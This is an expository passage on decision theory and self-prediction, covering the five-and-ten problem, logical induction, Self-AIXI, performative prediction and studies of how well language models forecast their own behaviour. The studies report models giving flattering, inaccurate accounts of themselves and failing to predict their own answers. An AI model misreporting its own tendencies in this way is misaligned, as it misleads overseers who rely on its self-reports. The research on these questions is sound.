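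One reader thought this was sane, because a program that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied by comparing the program to a chess player, who has to work out what a move leads to before she can call it insane. If she starts from "I would have to be mad to play that, so I would play the rest of the game badly", she may avoid a good move for no reason except that she avoids it. Demski's reply seems right, but it leaves open how the program should reason instead. The program is open to the first kind of spurious proof without the chicken rule and to this kind with it.

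### Taking each action now and then

If the program faces the same choice every day, it could take each note at random with a small probability, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. Because it sometimes takes the 10, it learns that doing so yields 10. This works only if the program can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those days as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. The program can prevent such predictions by taking a different action whenever it assigns too high a probability to one action, which is close to the chicken rule.

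A program can make the same mistake even when it is unsure what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would do many other foolish things. The program therefore has a well-defined forecast for going right, which is that the outcome would be terrible. If it goes left for this reason, it has repeated the mistake. Exploration helps because it makes the program sometimes go right while its circuits are working.

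The obvious drawback of trying actions at random is that some are too dangerous to try even once. Another is that a random action can have different results from the same action taken as a matter of policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard has an interviewer who can read her source code. She might get away with a single random theft, but the interviewer would not hire her if her code showed a policy of stealing.

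Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the program also gets a large reward, say 100, for being expected to take the 5. The predictor has no more information than the program about when the program will explore. If the program nearly always takes the 5, it usually gets 105. When it takes the 10 at random, the predictor still expected the 5, so it gets 110. It learns that the 10 is worth more and starts taking it regularly. The predictor then comes to expect the 10, and the program usually gets only 10. Random exploration, like pushing the barometer's needle at random moments, reveals the interventional forecast for a single action, with the prediction held fixed. A causal decision theorist would accept that as the right forecast for today's choice, but the program ends up with much less.

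### Prices in place of proofs

Another approach replaces proofs with probabilities. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so a program that knew its own code would be certain of its own action. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved, and improves them over time. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. Levine explains the algorithm as a stock market in sentences, where a sentence's price is its probability. The prices must be set so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

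Garrabrant shows that this alone doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the program will get 5 if it takes the 5, and nothing if it takes the 10. These bets set the prices, so the program takes the 5. The first bet is correct, and the second is called off because the program didn't take the 10. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day.

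In the simple version of the problem, the true payoffs are easy to prove, so a market that gave probability 1 to whatever had already been proved would avoid this. Garrabrant wants a method that also works when the payoffs are not easy to prove, so he adds exploration. That brings back the drawbacks of exploration and the problem in *Troll Bridge*, where a program using logical induction may cross the bridge safely for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and never cross again.

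*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids bets on untaken actions altogether. Its agent considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of the promises. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis would recommend taking the 10 and promise a reward of 10. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent eventually has to expect at least 10 each time. The agent also must not expect more than it gets on average, so it has to start taking the 10. A hypothesis that predicts a low reward for taking the 10 can't prevent this. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, so the theory doesn't determine what a program should do if it will be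 offered the notes only once.

### Leaving one's own act out of the reasoning

The program goes wrong because it uses facts about its own decision to work out what each note would pay. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes excluding such facts. Benson-Tilsen points out that the program can do this simply by working out what any program would get for taking the 10, which follows from the world's code alone. The result is an interventional forecast, and a program that relies on it takes the 10.

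Benson-Tilsen sets this method aside because he wants to understand programs that can recognise copies of themselves. Soares and Fallenstein give the standard example, a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program. Let *p* be the probability that the other program cooperates. If the first program treats its own move as an intervention, *p* stays the same whatever it does. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

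Some causal decision theorists accept this result and think the programs are right to defect. Soares and Fallenstein would rather intervene on the output of the algorithm that both programs run, so that both moves change together. But they don't know how to decide which other facts should change with it, for example if the opponent copies the program only 80 per cent of the time or runs the same algorithm in another programming language. The algorithm can have only one output, so they would have to say what would be true if a mathematical fact were different, and they are not sure that question has a general answer.

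A program could instead use conditional forecasts. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does this, and it treats its own actions as part of the universe it predicts. This lets it take account of a copy of itself, but it again needs forecasts for actions it may be sure it won't take.

### The chicken rule and Levi's weak form

Levi held that every option has to remain a serious possibility for the person deliberating. The chicken rule does much the same for a program, since a program that follows it in a sound system can never prove that it won't take any particular action. Nesov noted that the program therefore has a consistent theory of what would follow from each action. Levi worried that principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out unless every option remained possible, and the five-and-ten program has a similar problem. Once it has proved that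 it won't take the 10, it can prove anything about what taking the 10 leads to, so it can't usefully compare the notes.

However, the chicken rule governs what the program does, not what it believes. Levi tells the diner not to be certain, whereas the program may believe whatever it can prove but is set up to do anything it proves it won't do. This works only if the program is able to take an action it has proved it won't take. Levi would not count such an action as an option, though Hájek would.

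Levi's distinction between impossibility and probability zero matters here too. One version of the chicken rule applies when the program proves that it won't take an action, and another when it gives the action probability zero. Demski points out that the two coincide if the program's probabilities respect its proofs and everything it hasn't disproved has a positive probability. Levi's endless run of heads violates the second condition, because it is possible but has probability zero.

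None of this supports the strong form, because the program can still make forecasts when its act probabilities are intermediate. With a credence of 0.7 that it will take the 10, it can calculate a conditional forecast for each note, but if it is certain that it will take the 10, the ratio that defines its forecast for the 5 is 0/0. The repairs that use probabilities require the program's act probabilities to be strictly between 0 and 1.

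Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a program that chooses well cannot be certain of its choice. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the program's code leads it to choose the first option, and nothing otherwise. A program that knew every logical truth would know its own choice, but the other option would then be better, which contradicts the assumption that it chooses well. If the program instead had a credence of one-half that it would choose the first option, and used causal expected utilities, it would value both options at 0.5 and so have a stable act probability, like the traveller to Damascus.

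Being certain of what one will do isn't always harmful. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a person offered the two notes knows she will take the $10. If she imagines taking the $5, she may think she would have to be blind to do it, but she can still see that she would be worse off. She is certain because she has already compared the notes, whereas the program proves what it will do instead of comparing them.

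## A sequence model that acts by predicting its next action

The five-and-ten program searched for a reason to take one note or the other, but a sequence model can act without such a search. A sequence model is a program trained to predict how a sequence continues, such as the next word of a text or a driver's next move, and it acts when other software carries out its predictions. Language models write this way. The model gives every possible next word a probability, a sampling program draws one word at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the text is a command, other software may run it.

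Suppose a developer trains a model on recordings of a junction where 70 per cent of drivers turn left. The model learns to predict "left" with probability 0.7, which is a good forecast of what the next driver will do. The developer then connects the model to a car, which makes whichever turn a program samples from the model's prediction. The car turns left on about 70 per cent of its trips.

Sampling makes every forecast self-consistent. If the model had given "left" a probability of 0.2, the car would have turned left on 20 per cent of its trips, and 0.2 would have been correct. The car's own trips therefore can't show that one forecast is better than another, and the 0.7 comes entirely from the drivers in the recordings. If the software always takes the most probable turn instead, the car always goes left and the 0.7 is wrong. Except in an exact tie, only a forecast of 0 or 1 is then self-consistent.

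The act probability determines what the car does, whereas Spohn thought that act probabilities play no part in choosing. He could fairly reply that the car isn't deliberating. The car also isn't an agent in the sense used in AI research, provided its training rewarded only matching the recordings, although the drivers it copies were trying to reach destinations.

### The prize and the frog

Copying an expert by sampling actions from a model's predictions can fail even when the model predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Let Θ be the box with the prize, A the box opened, and O the result, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog.

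- P(Θ = 1) = P(Θ = 2) = 1/2
- P(A = a | Θ = θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise
- P(O = +1 | Θ = θ, A = a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

Someone who watches the expert without knowing where the prize is should give each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the watcher can work out that the prize is there:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

Now the model takes the expert's place, still with no information about where the prize is. It samples from its forecast and happens to draw box 1. If it treats this draw as it would treat the expert's choice, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1, just as it would have for box 2 if the model had drawn that instead. Yet the chosen box will contain a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

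They remove the error by treating the model's own act as an intervention. The expert's choice depended on Θ and the model's draw did not, so the draw leaves the probability of Θ where it was:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = 1/2

P(O = +1 | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The model would still learn where the prize is if it opened the box and found a frog. Ortega and colleagues write that one can't learn from one's own actions, "but only from their effects".

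A self-delusion can also survive evidence against it. Their second example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. A fallible expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the model begins with a credence of 0.2 that arm 3 is the best, pulls it and wins nothing. Its new credence depends on how it treats the pull:

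- As evidence: (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33
- As an intervention: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.08

In the first case, the model is more confident in arm 3 after pulling it and losing. The pull multiplied the odds that arm 3 is best by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull the best arm as any other particular arm, and the loss only divided them by three. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, with twenty pulls per run. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was pulling the best arm almost every time by the end of each run.

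Language models face the same problem with their own words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it, but it soon mentions cheeseburgers again. Its first claim is still in the transcript, and the chatbot treats that claim as evidence about the menu, as if it came from someone who had read the menu. The effect should be small when the rest of the conversation reveals a lot about the hidden fact, in this case what is on the menu.

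They also propose a way to train the model out of this error. The model makes its own move, then an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what she would have done at that point, and the model is scored on the probability it gave her move. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes. Recordings of experts aren't enough, because they show only what happened after the experts' own moves. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to train such a model from recordings alone.

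### When one's own act is evidence

Ramsey held that my present action may be evidence about the past for an onlooker, but not for me as I decide. The example of the two boxes suggests why this is often right. Someone watching the expert can learn where the prize is from her choice, but she learns nothing from it because she already knows. The model's draw gives no one any information about the prize because the two are unconnected.

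However, Ramsey contrasted the person acting with everyone else, whereas here it matters how the act came about. An onlooker who knows that the model drew a box at random should also infer nothing about the prize from the draw. And if something hidden does influence the actor, her act can be evidence of it for her too. In Egan's example, the woman's inclination to shoot is evidence that she has the lesion. Ortega and colleagues' rule is correct for a model whose draw is independent of the hidden state, but a model could be wrong about what causes its draw.

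To follow the rule, a machine must also track which events were its own actions. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a minimal "causal agent" that does this. It keeps one record of what its sensors detect and another of what its actuators do to the world, and learns how the two are related. In their view, causal relations are relations between these records, and an observer who can't see the records can describe the machine only in terms of heat and energy. A sequence model may instead receive its own words and its user's as a single stream of symbols.

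### Using a self-forecast to find the better action

A system can forecast its own actions without carrying out the forecast. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and searches possible futures for the best plan. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own behaviour from its history. It estimates the value of taking each available action now and then behaving as it predicts it will, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

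Suppose a delivery robot at a junction predicts that it will turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. It estimates a value of 4 for turning left and then continuing as it expects to, and a value of 9 for turning right.

- Sampling from the forecast: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5
- Taking the better action: 9

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so by the robot's own estimates, taking the better action is always at least as good as sampling. A robot that samples usually turns left, while one that works like Self-AIXI turns right, although it had given this a low probability. It adds the right turn to its record, so its next self-forecast gives right turns more weight, and over time it learns to predict its own improvements.

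Self-AIXI doesn't use the 0.7 to choose its action this turn. The only self-forecasts that affect its choice are of its later actions, which Spohn and Levi both allow. Self-AIXI has act probabilities, which the strong form forbids, but Spohn and Levi could accept how it uses its self-forecasts. It is an agent in the sense used in AI research, because it chooses each action for its effects.

A bad self-forecast can still lead to a worse choice. In the three-move game from the discussion of betting, player X can take a safe 9 or pass, and if Y passes the move back, X chooses between nothing and 10. Suppose Self-AIXI plays X repeatedly and is sure that Y will pass, but gives each of its own last moves a probability of one-half. It then values passing at only 5, so it takes the 9. It would take the 10 if it reached the last move, but it never gets there, so it never learns this unless it can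 infer it from its other choices. In the same way, Demski's robot never discovered that its motor worked.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but under assumptions that exclude cases like this. They conjecture that the main assumption holds except for some exotic sets of hypotheses. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the assumptions unjustified and instead has the agent occasionally take a random action. This is enough to prove that the agent ends up close to optimal. Player X would then sometimes pass at random, see itself take the 10, and start passing regularly.

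### Agents that learn about the world from their own acts

Self-AIXI separately updates its beliefs about itself from its actions and its beliefs about its environment from its observations, so the act of opening a box doesn't by itself change its view of where the prize is. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent treats its own actions as evidence about that whole universe.

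They considered treating actions as interventions but decided against it for two reasons. First, an agent that learns from its own actions can cooperate with a copy of itself. Second, today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily calculate the results of interventions.

This can bring back the delusion about the frog, but whether it lasts depends on the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be opening boxes as an informed expert would or opening them blindly. Whichever box it chooses, it expects the prize with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is too high. The first frog rules out the expert hypothesis, so the agent's forecast for the next pair of boxes is 0.5, which is correct. The slot-machine model couldn't recover in this way because in all its hypotheses an expert was choosing the arms, and none of them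 was true.

Meulemans and colleagues rely on a general version of this point. If the agent gives some weight to the true universe from the start, its predictions about itself and everything else converge on the truth. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on which universes it considers. They show that suitable sets of hypotheses exist, though their construction is idealised and far from a practical program. They also require the agent to give every possible action a probability above zero, so that the conditional forecasts are always defined. This requirement is as strict as Rabinowicz's version of the weak form, and it is useful for much the same reason as the chicken rule.

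### How well language models forecast themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models trained on the same facts about it. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about itself that an outsider couldn't get from its behaviour.

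*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models needed special training to do this, and that the models Binder and colleagues compared differ in many other ways. In its stricter comparison, a model's answers about language matched the probabilities it gives to sentences no better than a nearly identical model's answers did.

Knowing the second character of a response is also quite different from knowing how one tends to behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well twelve models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, know their own tendencies, using nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back, with a separate rate for each of many school and university subjects. The models then forecast these rates. The table gives the average correlation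 between forecast and behaviour, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the forecast was based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its record in similar situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer about it, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
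| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself therefore worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and it made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Larger models' forecasts about themselves were not detectably better than those of smaller models.

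Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. They subtracted the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, so that 0 means no better than the rule and 1 is the highest possible score. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly and said that adding a misleading statement wouldn't change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered incorrectly in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

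Training raised the scores, but most of the improvement did not come from giving models special access to themselves. After training, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. However, Zeng and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction in one other pair of models.

### Self-knowledge, a guess from outside, or a commitment

Most of these forecasts look like an outsider's guesses. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text and apply it to themselves. Unlike the smoker, who could look back on forty Sundays, a language model usually has no record of its past behavior. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that there is therefore little reason to expect a model to know how it would act when running as an agent. A model also has little insight into the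 process that selects its words. One setting controls how random that selection is, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models estimate it no better for themselves than for other models.

The evidence of self-knowledge is better in narrower tasks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes models trained to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the real weights at about 0.5. Untrained models' answers did not, so common sense can't explain the result, although the training may have taught the models a fact about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's kind of training. It raised one Llama model's accuracy in predicting its own single responses from 46 to 74 per cent, but barely improved its forecasts of its general behaviour,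 whose correlation with the actual behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model already computes something about its next response when it processes a prompt, so training can teach it to report this, whereas no single computation represents how it behaves across many situations.

Training models on records of their own general behaviour also changed that behaviour. On one measure of how readily a model agrees, a Llama model shifted by 0.27 and a Gemma model by 0.05. A forecast learned this way is self-consistent only if it still fits the model's behaviour after training.

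A forecast could also be a commitment, if making it led the model to do what it had forecast. These experiments aren't designed to detect that. Zeng and colleagues, for example, collect a model's forecasts separately from the behaviour they concern, so the forecasts can't influence it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task closer to the philosophers' case, in which a model reads an ethical dilemma and gives the probability of each conclusion it might reach after reasoning step by step. The instructions tell it not to solve the dilemma yet, which rules out answering transparently, by deciding what to conclude. A test for commitment would compare the conclusions the model later reaches when it can see its forecast with those it reaches when it can't.

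A model's statement about what it will do probably has some effect on what it does. After writing "I will refuse", the model predicts what comes next, and people who write those words usually do refuse. The statement can therefore help make itself true, whereas the chatbot's sentence about cheeseburgers couldn't put them on the menu. If a model only imitates, its commitments would be about as reliable as those of the people it learned from. If one in five of those people stayed off cigarettes after announcing that they had quit, the model would keep to the same announcement about one time in five.

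## A forecast published to the people it is about

When a language model writes "I will refuse", the announcement mainly affects what it writes next, whereas a published election forecast affects other people. Some voters respond by backing the likely winner, and others stay at home because the result looks settled, so a figure that was right when the pollster worked it out can be wrong by polling day.

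Let q be the published probability of an event, and let f(q) be its true probability once people have read q and reacted. In the notation for interventional forecasts, f(q) is P(event | do(publish q)). A forecast is self-consistent if f(q) = q. Every forecast of the car that sampled its turns was self-consistent, but human readers rarely react in a way that makes every possible forecast self-consistent.

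### Three ways of reacting

Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate's chance of winning is

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If the pollster publishes 0.3, the true chance becomes 0.34 and her forecast is too low. If she publishes 0.9, it becomes 0.82 and her forecast is too high. The only forecast that is still correct after she publishes it is 0.5, the solution to q = 0.1 + 0.8q.

Now suppose the event is a run on a bank. If the published probability of a run is below 0.5, depositors leave their money in, and the true probability is 0.05. Otherwise they hurry to withdraw it, and the true probability is 0.95. The only self-consistent forecasts are 0.05 and 0.95.

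Finally, suppose the event is a traffic jam on a bridge. If the published probability is below 0.5, drivers take the bridge and the true probability of a jam is 0.8. If the published probability is 0.5 or more, many drivers go another way and the true probability is 0.2. A forecast below 0.5 is therefore too low and a forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, so no forecast is self-consistent.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) also uses bank runs and traffic jams as examples. It calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even when she could not have made a correct private one. In that case, her main difficulty is getting people to believe her.

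### The theorems of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it was about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that came in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

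Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the published probability q along the bottom and the true probability f(q) up the side. A diagonal runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(q) = q. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

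The function f for the bridge jumps across the diagonal at 0.5, as the contrarian smoker's response does. If drivers' thresholds differed slightly, f might instead fall steadily from 0.8 at q = 0.45 to 0.2 at q = 0.55, and 0.5 would be self-consistent. Continuity guarantees a self-consistent forecast but isn't required for one. The function for the bank run also jumps, but it meets the diagonal on both sides of the jump.

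Large crowds often have varied thresholds, but assuming so is less safe where one institution applies a single cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level. Students just below that level are much more likely to graduate than students just above it.

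The theorems also don't tell a forecaster how to find the right figure. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know f, including how far people will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless a public forecast uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

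### Telling a contrarian what she will do

The physicist Donald MacKay thought that nobody could reliably tell a person what she was about to choose. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines a "super-observer" who knows everything about the brain of someone choosing between porridge and prunes. If the observer keeps quiet, he may be able to predict her choice. But if he gives her the prediction in writing, reading it changes the brain state he based it on. If he corrects the prediction to allow for this effect, he must also allow for the effect of the correction, and so on without end. For her, the prediction becomes "merely an invitation to choose how to act".

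The regress need not be endless, because the observer can work out what she would do after reading each of the two possible notes. There are four cases:

- She has porridge whatever the note says, so a note saying "porridge" is correct.
- She has prunes whatever the note says, so a note saying "prunes" is correct.
- She has whatever the note says, so either note is correct.
- She has the opposite, so neither note is correct.

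MacKay's claim holds only in the last case. The 1954 theorems don't apply there, because they require a continuous range of outcomes and there is nothing between "porridge" and "prunes".

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the contrarian's case to one equation. A predictor has to write 0 or 1, and someone reads the prediction and then chooses the other number. If the prediction is P, her choice is not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P. Knowing more about her doesn't help. Suppose everyone knows the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that she will choose 1. But if the predictor wrote 1, she would choose 0.

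The blog post about Bob the rebel, *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, presents the conflict as three assumptions that can't all be true: one process can accurately predict any process, another always defies predictions about itself, and someone can run the two together. The post tentatively rejects the first, which would mean that we can't always predict a free person, even with full information about her. It describes this as not very worrying, since the failures occur where the prediction affects what it predicts.

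A contrarian needn't have free will. As Rummens and Cuypers note, a computer program can easily output 1 when it reads 0, and 0 when it reads 1. Ismael likewise holds in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that it is easy to show such a device is physically possible in a deterministic world. MacKay agrees that a brain could be wholly determined and still defy predictions. He thinks this power to defy predictions is the freedom we feel when we choose, and he uses it to distinguish voluntary acts from sneezes.

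But the program can defy predictions too, so being able to defy them isn't enough for free choice. It may not be necessary either. Someone who hates prunes will have porridge whatever the note says, and her choice seems as free as the contrarian's. MacKay could reply that she has the power to take the prunes but never uses it. But then her freedom doesn't require that nobody can tell her what she will do. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) rejects the use of such cases to support the view that free will is compatible with determinism. The contrarian's case does show that a predictor may know something about her that it cannot correctly tell her.

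### Retraining and steering

A forecaster who doesn't know f can publish a figure, observe how often the event happens, and publish that frequency next time. Companies do something similar when they retrain a model on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cases and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default on a loan and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

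"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two ways a predictor can be best. A stable predictor has the lowest error on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal predictor has the lowest error when each predictor is judged on the data its own use would produce. For a single probability graded by squared error, a stable forecast is the same as a self-consistent one.

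Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. For example, if the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2q when the forecast is q, the stable forecast is 0.75, with an expected squared error of about 0.188. The optimal forecast is 0.83, even though the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin easier to predict, which reduces the expected error to 0.183.

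The two can be much further apart when the forecast has more influence. In the election, where f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, the expected squared error is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = 0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q)

The expected error is highest, at 0.25, for a forecast of 0.5, which is the only forecast that would come true. The pollster could cut the error to 0.1 by publishing 0 or 1, because voters would then make the result nearly certain.

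Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" for reducing error by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, and "learning" for fitting the data that people already produce. A pollster paid for accuracy would have a reason to steer. If she published a forecast of 1 for that reason, she would be an agent in the sense used in work on AI.

Retraining, by contrast, is a way to find stable predictors. A pollster who starts at 0.3 publishes 0.34 and then 0.372, moving a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5 each round. The bank forecaster settles at 0.05 or 0.95, depending on which side of 0.5 she starts. The bridge forecaster alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

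Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if the error measure is smooth and strongly curved and

εβ/γ < 1

ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how much the slope of the error depends on the data, and γ how strongly the error curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. When the model predicts a single probability and is scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition requires f to be less steep than the diagonal everywhere. In the election, f has a slope of 0.8, so it meets the condition.

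Retraining can also fail to find a self-consistent forecast even when one exists. On the smoothed version of the bridge, 0.5 is self-consistent, but f is six times as steep as the diagonal there. A forecaster who starts at 0.49 publishes 0.56 next, then alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. She could find 0.5 by repeatedly halving an interval and testing its midpoint, but this works only when the forecast is a single number. For models with many parameters, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable predictor becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game once the ratio is even slightly above 1. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for that problem.

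### Forecasts that are right on average

A forecaster can avoid these difficulties by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that she can efficiently find random forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react to them. On the bridge, she could toss a coin each day to decide whether to publish 0.5 or 0.499. The probability of a jam is 0.2 after she publishes 0.5 and 0.8 after she publishes 0.499, so jams happen on half of all days, which is close to her average forecast of 0.4995.

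This is a weak kind of correctness. A driver who reads the third decimal place can tell that 0.499 means a jam is likely. Perdomo's method can guarantee much more than agreement with the overall average, including agreement within many groups of people. But his specific guarantees use tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, so the tests would barely distinguish 0.5 from 0.499.

Perdomo himself shows that forecasts can pass all such tests and still be of little use. In his example, the true probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower when the forecast is above 0.5. Choosing randomly among forecasts near 0.5 passes the tests, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Publishing a forecast of 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01.

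Farina and Perdomo extended the approach in 2026 to predictions that change people's recorded characteristics as well as their outcomes. They start with any "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average error ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model on the same data. If the forecaster picks at random among all the models the method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond. The bridge forecaster could use a simple method of this kind by publishing the frequency of jams over all days so far, not just the latest ones. Her forecasts would approach 0.5 from both sides.

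*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds similar behaviour in language models retrained on text that language models wrote. Stability isn't always desirable in this case, because repeated retraining can make the text less varied.

### Telling people that an AI has predicted their choice

People can also react to the existence of a forecast without knowing its content. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 1,305 people, using versions of Newcomb's problem with an AI as the supposed predictor, although no AI had made any predictions. Box A always held $1, and Box B supposedly held $3 only if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B. The participants knew that the contents were already fixed.

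The table shows the share of participants who took only Box B or made the equivalent choice in a hypothetical story. In the first two studies, the comparison groups heard that a random device had filled the box. In the third, the comparison group's story had no predictor.

| Study | People in the study | Comparison | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| 2, no contact with the AI | 601 in both parts | 15.3% | 45.0% |
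| 2, after a conversation with the AI | | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| 3, hypothetical stories | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Across the first two studies, believing that an AI had made a prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39. Naito and Shirado estimate that this shift cost participants between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent of their earnings, depending on what the AI was set to predict. In one story in the third study, a company had already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether she would attend interviews elsewhere. Some people declined another interview. The effect was somewhat larger when a human expert made the prediction instead of an AI, and 36.6 per cent then made the equivalent choice.

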